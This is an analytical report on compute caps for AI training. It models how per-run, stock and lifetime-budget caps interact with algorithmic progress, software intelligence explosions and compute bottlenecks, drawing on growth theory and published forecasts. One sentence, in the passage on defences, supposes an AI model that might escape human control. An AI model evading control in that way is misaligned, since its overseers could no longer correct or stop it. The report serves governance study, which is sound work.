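A cap set ten times lower adds 2.1 years to the delay at r = 3, one year at r = 10 and about seven months at r = 60. On its own, a stricter cap can only add a fixed delay like this, and the same goes for the choice between the three designs. A stock cap may permit a larger or smaller run than a given per-run cap, but the difference is a constant factor, which changes the delay by a fixed number of months or years. (A lifetime budget can make growth slower than r if its holders spend it early, but they can avoid that by saving.) Any lasting difference between the designs must therefore come from their effect on r, which depends on how much they hinder the search for better recipes.

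### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The idea of a shrinking cap is at least as old as Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years as training became more efficient. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty with a yearly conference in Geneva. Miotti also expects the cap to be reduced, but the draft has no rule for the size of the reductions.

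The limit has to be divided by r every year, and how hard that is depends on the design of the cap. Under a per-run cap, officials change a number and inspectors have to look for smaller runs. A stock cap requires taking two-thirds of the chips out of service in the first year at r = 3, and nine-tenths at r = 10. Even if every factory stopped production and a fifth of the chips wore out each year, the stock would shrink far too slowly. The same chips run existing models, so customers would lose service unless inference became more efficient at a similar pace. Under a lifetime budget, unspent FLOP would have to shrink by a factor of r each year, or holders could get past the ceiling by saving it until software improved.

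An annual budget that shrinks this fast permits little computation in total. At r = 3, all the FLOP it would ever permit add up to 1.5 times the first year's allowance, and at r = 10 they add up to 1.1 times. If the budget covers inference as well as training, this is close to shutting AI down, at least in terms of physical computation.

The bigger difficulty is choosing r for the schedule. If a treaty lowers the cap threefold a year and recipes improve tenfold, legal runs overshoot the intended ceiling by a factor of 11 after two years and about 400 after five. If the treaty assumes tenfold improvement and recipes improve only threefold, the cap is about 400 times tighter than necessary after five years. The first mistake is worse for anyone worried about catastrophe, since people can copy a dangerous model once it exists. So a cautious regulator would choose a high r. But at r = 60, the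 cap falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in thirteen months, and few governments would accept that based on such an uncertain estimate.

r may be lower under a cap than the usual estimates suggest, because part of the measured progress comes from developers using more compute. Some improvements, such as the Transformer, help more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works through figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold given the actual growth in compute, but it would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every thirteen months instead of every seven, for an r of about 1.9. If the same rate held at 10^24 FLOP, a shrinking cap would take about seven years, rather than four, to reach 10^22 FLOP.

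Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, and that the case for banning research is therefore weaker. But the evidence is thin, because it concerns only how well models predict text after pre-training, and almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. It provides little information about post-training or better data. Basing a treaty on r = 1.9 would therefore be quite risky.

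Regulators could instead adjust the cap as they learn. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given performance level with less compute than the previous best. Regulators then wouldn't need a forecast, but they could correct the cap only after somebody had trained the more efficient model. Companies would also have a reason to hide good recipes or let their models underperform in tests, since an impressive result would lower everyone's cap. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute for regulation at present, partly because outsiders may need proprietary information to check it.

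Frequent reviews would reduce the safety margin each limit needs. Between two yearly conferences, the capability of legal runs rises by the full factor r, so the delegates would have to set each new limit r times below the level they fear. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing compute thresholds at least every couple of months. Over two months, effective compute at a fixed limit rises by 20 percent at r = 3 and roughly doubles at r = 60.

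They also point out that risk can change while capability stays constant. If defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases improve, the same model becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. Better defences help most against misuse by people. For a model that might escape human control, the regulator would need some other reason to think a given level of capability had become safer.

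## Growth theory: when a compute cap also slows the search for better recipes

If a law takes compute away from researchers, it should lower r, the yearly factor by which recipes improve. The effects of the three caps can then differ by much more than a fixed delay. Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and several recent papers apply it to AI.

### How research turns into better recipes

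The equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. It belongs to semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research drives technology but lasting growth needs ever more research. With software efficiency S as the technology, it reads

S'/S = R^λ × S^(−β)

S' is the speed at which S rises, so S'/S is its growth rate. R is research input, meaning the people, AI agents and experiment compute that go into developing new recipes.

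The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more research is done in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, doubling R raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, because teams duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling S halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers can't make twice, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

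Multiplying both sides by S^β gives S^(β−1) × S' = R^λ. The left side is the rate of change of S^β, divided by β. Adding up over time from a starting value S0 then gives

S^β = S0^β + β × ∫R^λ dt

So past research affects S only through the integral, which adds up research input over time after raising it to the power λ. A cap affects recipes only by changing that total. Tadepalli uses the same formula to study whether progress accelerates on a fixed set of chips, not to compare legal limits. The results for each cap below are calculated directly from the formula and are not published findings.

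The equation itself is open to dispute. The main evidence for it is that many industries have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that this also fits a rival theory, in which people drop a product once it becomes too hard to improve and start on a new one. If AI researchers can keep moving to new approaches, β for the whole field could be close to zero, and a constant amount of research would keep S growing exponentially.

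### Recipe progress under each cap

Suppose for now that people do the thinking and that R is proportional to the compute they have for research. Suppose also that S starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year if that rate continued.

A per-run cap alone barely reduces R, since a developer can keep buying chips for more small runs. If R grows by a factor of g each year, S eventually grows by a factor of g^(λ/β) each year. With λ = β and R tripling every year, recipes also keep improving threefold a year, so the arithmetic for a constant r still holds. The cap stops researchers from testing recipes at larger scales, but a recipe that helps only above the cap is no use to anyone who obeys it. A share cap cuts R at first but also lets it grow afterward.

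A fixed stock of chips is very different. Once developers have moved as many chips as they can from customers to research, R is constant, and the formula becomes

S^β = S0^β + β × R^λ × t

After a while, S grows roughly as t^(1/β), a power of time. It keeps rising for ever, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

| | S after 5 years | S after 10 years | Years until S = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
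| Constant threefold growth | 243 | 59,000 | 4.2 |
| Fixed research input, β = 0.5 | 14 | 42 | 16 |
| Fixed research input, β = 1 | 6.5 | 12 | 90 |
| Fixed research input, β = 2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4,600 |

In this model, a stock cap therefore doesn't limit how high capability can eventually rise, but at β = 1 it can delay high levels by decades or centuries. An annual budget that counts research has the same effect.

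The strictness of the stock cap also matters more than it did with a constant r, because a stricter cap now slows growth as well as adding a fixed delay. The time to reach a given S is proportional to 1 ÷ R^λ. If the law leaves researchers a tenth of the compute, every improvement in S takes ten times as long at λ = 1, and about three times as long at λ = 0.5.

A lifetime budget that includes research can set a real ceiling on effective compute. At λ = 1, the integral of R is the total amount of research, so it doesn't matter when developers do it. If the budget allows ten years of research at the starting rate and β = 1, S can never exceed 12. Even if a final run could use the whole budget again, its effective compute would be at most 12 times the budget. Saving the budget until recipes improve no longer helps, because recipes don't improve unless developers use compute to search for better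 ones.

The ceiling disappears if λ is below 1, because slow research is then more productive per FLOP. If developers spread a budget B evenly over T years, the integral equals B^λ × T^(1−λ), which grows without limit as T increases. With λ = 0.5 and the same ten-year budget, S reaches 12 if the research takes ten years, 23 if it takes forty and 111 if it takes a thousand. That growth may still be slow enough for most purposes.

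If λ is above 1, developers should instead spend the budget as fast as they can. At λ = 1.4, using the ten-year budget in a single year raises S to about 29. Spending it even faster would raise S further, so the budget puts a ceiling on S only when combined with a stock cap. Growth theorists usually assume that λ is at most 1, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages the central estimates for three fields of AI research and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Those estimates use the number of published authors to measure research labour, so they may not apply to compute.

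### When AI systems do the research

This changes if AI systems replace the human researchers. Better software then reduces the compute each AI researcher needs, so the same chips can run more of them, and they can improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress driven by this feedback loop, without any additional chips.

Existing chips could run a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much compute to run as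 today's models.

Let K be the compute that runs the AI researchers. If their efficiency improves in step with S, then R = K × S, and the growth equation becomes

S'/S = K^λ × S^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β:

- If λ < β, S grows as a power of time, roughly t^(1/(β−λ)). At β = 1 and λ = 0.5, that is the square of time, where human research on the same chips gave a straight line.
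- If λ = β, S grows exponentially.
- If λ > β, every improvement speeds up the next by more than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. In the equation, S even reaches infinity at a finite date.

Using their average values, Chan and colleagues find that each doubling of S takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The doublings add up to about 19 months, at which point S becomes infinite and the equation no longer applies.

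The condition for an explosion, λ > β, doesn't depend on K, so a stricter stock cap can postpone the explosion but can't prevent it. The wait is proportional to 1 ÷ K^λ, so if λ = 1, having a tenth of the chips makes the wait ten times as long.

A lifetime budget can still prevent it, but only below a critical size. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.7, and measure the budget in years of AI research at the starting rate:

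| Lifetime budget for AI research | Highest S the budget allows |
|---|---:|
| 1 year | 3.8 |
| 2 years | 36 |
| 2.5 years | 330 |
| 3 years | 3 million |
| 3.04 years or more | no ceiling |

Near the critical size, a small mistake has very large consequences. The critical budget is 4.6 years if β is 0.8 and 2.3 years if β is 0.6, and nobody can measure β precisely enough to tell these cases apart. If λ is below 1 but above β, no size is safe in the long run, because developers can exceed the critical total by spending slowly.

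### Whether λ exceeds β

Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Published central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, according to Tadepalli, whose own estimate is 1.07. Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1, so the evidence leans only slightly towards acceleration under full automation.

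Like the usual estimates of r, these are probably too high for someone designing a cap, because compute was growing over the same period, as Chan and colleagues note. Other errors make them too low. Most estimates leave out post-training and treat better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, though even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not match one genius.

Tadepalli tries to separate quality from quantity, using a model in which AI can do only some research tasks. Efficiency determines how much work AI does on those tasks, and capability determines how many tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws from the plausible values,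 though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Uncertainty about how fast it improves accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

In September 2026, the feedback was probably still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure capability in points on an index from Epoch AI. They calculate that one more point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for such an acceleration, and they estimate that each point has raised it by around 9 percent since coding agents became available. They call the calculation rough, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of them write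 that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more research, creating another feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if this loop and the technological ones together overcome diminishing returns. Under a per-run cap, a company can still spend its revenue on more research chips. Under a stock cap, it can only bid for chips that others already have, so the total stays the same.

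### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

The condition λ > β treats AI labour as the only input to research. But researchers also have to run experiments, and a stock cap fixes the compute available for them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this caveat about models of a software explosion on fixed compute. If every new idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

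Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets a limit on output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI labour produces an explosion with all chips held fixed:

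- At σ > 1, the condition is still λ > β.
- At σ = 1, λ has to exceed β even after multiplication by labour's weight in research. With the average values of 1.40 and 1.01, labour would need a weight of at least 72 percent.
- At σ < 1, an explosion requires β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then produce one without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

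How low σ is below 1 still matters, because it determines how much AI labour can speed up research before compute stops it. Tom Davidson calculates this maximum in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving labour and compute equal weight. (Davidson writes the formula with a parameter ρ, which equals 1 − 1/σ.)

| σ | Maximum speed-up with unlimited AI labour and fixed compute |
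|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. A study of American manufacturing found about 0.7, and Epoch AI has argued that a value like that would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

Even without an explosion, a large speed-up in research would considerably weaken a stock cap. Once research reaches its maximum speed, S goes back to growing as a power of time, but faster. In the example with β = 1, a 32-fold speed-up would raise S to 36 within a year and about 350 within ten, compared with 2 and 12 without AI researchers.

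Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, for several reasons. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that raising every researcher at a company to the level of its best would speed up progress sixfold. Factories may also need years to reorganise around a sudden abundance of labour, while AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

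Davidson also finds the low maximum speeds hard to believe, because unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise all the software involved. On this view, a speed-up of less than tenfold would be surprisingly small. This is an intuition, as Davidson more or less admits by saying that a sceptic could accept the low maximum.

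The most important disagreement is about what compute contributes to research. Davidson argues that research needs experiments rather than FLOP as such, and that better recipes let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If S multiplies both the AI workforce and the number of useful experiments, total research input rises in proportion to S whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > β.

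A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. A more efficient recipe doesn't let developers run more of these, because they also use it to train a stronger model at the frontier. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict need for frontier-scale experiments, but weaker evidence against a partial need, because the number of researchers and the total compute for experiments both grew quickly in those years.

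### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu try to measure σ directly at AI companies. They use 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. If so, the way the mix changes when compute gets cheaper relative to wages should show how easily one replaces the other.

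They analyse the data in two ways and get opposite answers. If the input is raw compute, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it. If the input is the number of experiments at frontier scale, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The price of frontier-scale experiments rose faster than researchers' wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them.

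The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's research compute, which put it at a third of the company's training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they point out, this assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to guess many of the wages, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research.

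But the choice between the two versions matters less under a per-run cap. Frontier-scale experiments became scarce because the largest runs kept growing. A per-run cap stops that growth, while the company can keep adding chips for research. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the company has 10^26 FLOP a year for experiments, it can run a hundred full-size experiments a year, and a thousand once it has ten times the compute. A per-run cap therefore removes the bottleneck that might otherwise prevent an explosion. A stock cap leaves that bottleneck in place, and if the second estimate is right, recipes would improve only about as fast as the fixed supply of experiments allowed.

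Davidson's overall estimate is a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive and propose experiments to settle it. A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would make this less expensive. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until the question is settled, people who calibrate simulations have to assume an answer.

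### Limits on speed and on software efficiency

Nobody expects S to reach infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it would do so only if the time between AI generations shrank rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least three months to train, S can jump by more each time but stays finite at every date. Frontier training runs can take that long or longer, although developers may be able to shorten the cycle by post-training an existing model. Ord also gives equations for growth that outpaces every exponential without ever reaching infinity, so an explosion can be extremely fast without a mathematical singularity.

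S must also have some physical limit, since a computation can't deliver unlimited capability per FLOP. Some components are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip software, which can improve at most twofold if it already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity. Other components have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden include the distance to this limit in their model, because that distance determines how far an explosion could go.

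If S has such a limit, even a per-run cap puts a ceiling on effective compute, but that ceiling could be far too high to be useful. If recipes can still improve a millionfold, a run of 10^24 FLOP could eventually have an effective compute of 10^30, thousands of times that of the largest runs of 2025. To set a safe cap on this basis, a government would have to know both the limit of S and the effective compute at which AI becomes dangerous, and nobody knows either.

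## Simulations of reduced or frozen research compute

Forecasters have used growth equations like these to calculate how much slower AI would improve with less compute. In one exercise, progress is six times slower, while in another it is delayed by about a year. Most of the difference comes from what happens to research compute after the cap takes effect, in particular whether it can grow again.

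### Cutting research compute tenfold

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress using a simulation called the AI Futures Model. One of the model's milestones is Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give median dates for this milestone between November 2027 and January 2030, assuming that only technology limits the pace.

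In July 2026, researchers used the model to simulate the company suddenly losing nine-tenths of its compute when AI reaches some milestone. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI research agents and final training runs, and total compute then stays constant. In the median simulation, the company takes about six times as long to reach a later milestone, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

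The slowdown from a cut is measured here against a company that keeps all its compute but can't add any more. It would be larger measured against a company that keeps buying chips, because a freeze alone slows progress. In other runs of the same model, with parameters that put Automated Coder in 2030, stopping all growth in experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delayed the milestone to 2039, so three years of progress took twelve. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031. A freeze removes only future growth, so it has no effect on the first day and little in the first year or two, while a cut has its full effect immediately.

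### Training as a flow

Several older models of AI progress use E = C × S, where C is all the training compute a developer has ever used. The July study replaces this with

E' = T × S

E' is the rate at which effective compute grows, and T is the training compute used per year. A better recipe then increases the effective compute gained from later FLOPs, but not from those already used.

The older formula works tolerably well while everything grows smoothly. It has no good way to represent a sudden cut, because the cut reduces T, and T isn't in the formula. A modeller has to turn it into a statement about C, and there are two ways to do so:

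- Divide C by ten. Effective compute then drops tenfold overnight, as if the company had lost its best model and had to retrain from scratch. In reality it still has the weights, and can keep improving that model and using it for research. This overstates the slowdown.
- Leave C as it is, and let it grow slowly or not at all. Every new recipe then improves all past training for free, so E keeps rising as fast as S does. This understates the slowdown, since a company has to spend compute to get a new recipe into a model.

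A simple example shows how far apart the versions are. Suppose T has been growing fivefold a year and S threefold. The cut then comes, compute stays constant, and S somehow keeps tripling. With E = 1 just before the cut:

| Years after the cut | E = C × S, with C divided by ten | E' = T × S, with T divided by ten | E = C × S, with C unchanged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
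| 2 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 27 |

The middle column also shows why progress slows by the full factor of ten and then partly recovers. The growth rate of E is T × S ÷ E, so dividing T by ten immediately divides this rate by ten, and E goes from growing fifteenfold a year to growing 1.3-fold. But S is now growing faster than E, so the rate starts to rise. By the third year E is growing 2.7-fold a year, and its growth approaches threefold, the growth rate of S. It can't return to fifteenfold, because T has stopped growing.

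### Where the factor of six comes from

S wouldn't really keep tripling, since the company has also lost most of its experiments. Let q be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort (R^λ in the growth equation), and let N be the eventual slowdown at any given level of capability. The study derives N in three steps:

- Once growth has settled down, E and S grow at the same rate g, so E = T × S ÷ g.
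- The restricted company has T ÷ 10 and grows at g ÷ N. To have the same E, it needs an S that is 10 ÷ N times as high.
- Its recipes therefore improve more slowly for two reasons. It does less research, and it is further along in using up the easy ideas. This gives N = q × (10 ÷ N)^β.

Solving for N gives

N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

| Fall in research effort, q | N at β = 0.5 | N at β = 1 | N at β = 2 |
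|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no fall) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 (in full proportion to compute) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the cut does no harm to research, but progress would still slow by a factor of two to five, because the company has to make up for the missing training compute with better recipes, and those get harder to find.

The second row is close to what the model's builders assume for current conditions. They interviewed and surveyed AI researchers and concluded that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort 2.8-fold, which would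 barely change the result. The agreement adds only a little confidence, because neither number comes from an experiment that took compute away from researchers.

Later in the simulation, AI systems do most of the coding and experiment compute becomes the main constraint. In the model, extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most about 15-fold. The slowdown still depends little on when the cut comes. With the median parameters, it stays between 5.2 and about 6 across capability levels, and a cut two years before Automated Coder gives a median of about 5.

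Most of the uncertainty in N comes from another input, the current rate of software progress. If recipes are improving very quickly for the amount of research going into them, ideas can't be getting harder to find very fast, so β is low and a cut has less effect. If recipes are improving slowly, β is high and N approaches ten. The only other input that matters much is the poll-based estimate of the response to experiment compute.

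A related question is whether AI labour or compute is behind the recent acceleration. METR has estimated that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research compute to match. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share below half, which Tadepalli takes as a point in favour of restricting R&D compute. A cap would then remove much of what has been speeding research up.

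Two simplifications in the July study skew its results in opposite directions. First, it treats all AI training as one continuous run that never has to start again. Real developers sometimes need to start from scratch, for example to change a model's architecture, and that would take a restricted company much longer. Second, it assumes that a restricted company cuts every use of compute in proportion. A real company would protect whichever use helped it most, so it should do somewhat better than the simulated one.

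According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the underlying model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, and it leaves out AI systems that speed up chip design and production. That omission hardly matters under a fixed stock of chips, but it could matter a lot under a cap that lets the total grow. Until 2026 the model also left out the time needed to train an AI model with a new recipe, and its builders suspect they may have missed similar delays.

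The delay from a sixfold slowdown depends on how long a company would take with frozen compute. If it needed eighteen months to get from Automated Coder to some dangerous level, the cut would stretch that to nine years; if it needed two months, to one year.

### The one-year estimate for a share cap

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent share cap would cause a one-year delay, under a policy that lets research compute recover. They say they have little confidence in any particular detail of the proposal.

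A rough calculation, separate from theirs, gives a similar answer. Going from the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure to 15 percent cuts research compute 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute grows threefold a year, it takes 16 months to grow 4.3-fold. Under the cap, the company therefore always has as much research compute as it would otherwise have had 16 months earlier.

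Progress can't fall much more than 16 months behind in that case. The delay should be shorter, since the company keeps all its human researchers and everything it learned before 2027, so a year is plausible. The lag in research compute would be 25 months if total compute grew only twofold a year and 11 months if it grew fivefold, so the companies that add compute fastest would lose the least time.

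If the government also froze the company's total compute, the same 4.3-fold cut would have a much larger effect. With the poll-based response to compute and β between 1 and 2, the formula for N gives a lasting slowdown of around threefold compared with a freeze alone. The share cap delays every level by about the same interval, whereas the frozen amount slows progress throughout.

AI Futures Project has also simulated its own compute shares, starting at Automated Coder. The simulation assumes that the required safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so companies in effect have 10 percent for capabilities instead of 5. The group's nine-month lag on models used for AI research allows faster progress than these shares do at low levels of capability, but slower progress at high levels.

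In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) would ideally combine a compute cap with a deployment lag, because the cap would slow things down immediately and the lag would do so over the longer term. They consider a cap alone about as good as a lag alone, or slightly better.

### Slower growth in compute

Compute may also grow more slowly without any law, because companies run short of money or data centres. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

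Their model uses the same growth law for recipes, with experiment compute as the only research input, so S eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates, the horizon has to be a power of effective compute. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

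The model assumes that no amount of AI labour can make up for missing experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues say the model applies only until such an explosion starts, if one does. When the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, based on rough figures for OpenAI and assuming its staff keeps growing at its old rate.

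Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025. In those projections, growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast has AI agents completing one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. The projections are more than a year old, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative.

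They test one part of the theory on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same recipe but differ in training compute, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It roughly does, and a single slope for both families explains 91 percent of the variation within each family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same amount of text as the smaller ones, which is inefficient, and correcting for this raises the figure to 95 percent.

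The test uses only 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattens somewhat at the top. When they allow for that flattening, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven, so the shape of the curve matters about as much as the compute forecast. More importantly, the test holds the recipe constant. It supports the link from effective compute to capability, but provides no evidence that slower compute growth would slow the search for better recipes. Most of the theory's relevance to caps depends on that second link.

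### No simulation of a per-run cap

None of the three studies simulates a cap on single training runs that leaves research compute unrestricted. The July study cuts training and experiments together, and it treats training as one endless run, so it has no separate runs to limit. Larsen and Dean cap all capabilities R&D. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments grow in proportion. The results are therefore much more informative about a stock cap or an R&D budget than about the draft treaties' training-run limits of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

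The time-horizon model can give a first guess at the effect of each cap. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, before they tie the two kinds of compute together, horizon growth is proportional to the growth of training compute plus λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If a per-run cap stopped training compute from growing and experiment compute kept growing as before, the horizon would keep growing at about half its old rate. This assumes that researchers would learn as much from experiments as before, even though no experiment may exceed the cap. A stock cap would eventually stop both kinds of compute from growing, and exponential growth in the horizon would gradually die out.

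## Measured rates of improvement at equal training compute

All the formulas and simulations above need a figure for how fast training recipes are improving now. Researchers estimate this rate mostly from models that companies have released. For each model, they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute, which many developers keep secret.

With data on enough models, researchers can calculate two rates. The first is how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and a cap would have to shrink at that rate to hold capability constant. The second is how much capability rises each year at equal training compute, which is the improvement a fixed per-run cap would still allow.

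The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through those models. Often there are only a few of them. The alternative is to fit one equation relating compute, capability and time to all the models. This uses more of the data, but gives a wrong estimate if the equation is wrong.

### Threefold a year in text prediction

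The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of capability was how well each model predicts text in Wikipedia articles and in an older standard collection, the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law in which the prediction error falls as the model gets more weights (N) and more training data (D):

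error = A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fits an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of weights (N) and amount of training data (D). The equation lets each weight and each piece of data count for more every year, at a constant rate of growth. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of software efficiency. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, the paper estimates that the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, usually rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

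The switch to the Transformer brought a one-time 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with nearly enough compute for such a comparison.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good recipes on any date. Anson Ho, a joint first author, has since called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the interval for the yearly factor widens to between 1.5 and 64.

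### Capability gained at fixed compute

Predicting Wikipedia text is not very similar to the abilities that worry governments. Benchmarks of mathematics, coding or science are closer, but models usually reach the top of each one within a few years, which is too short for a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by using 1,324 scores to place the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model improves. Models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

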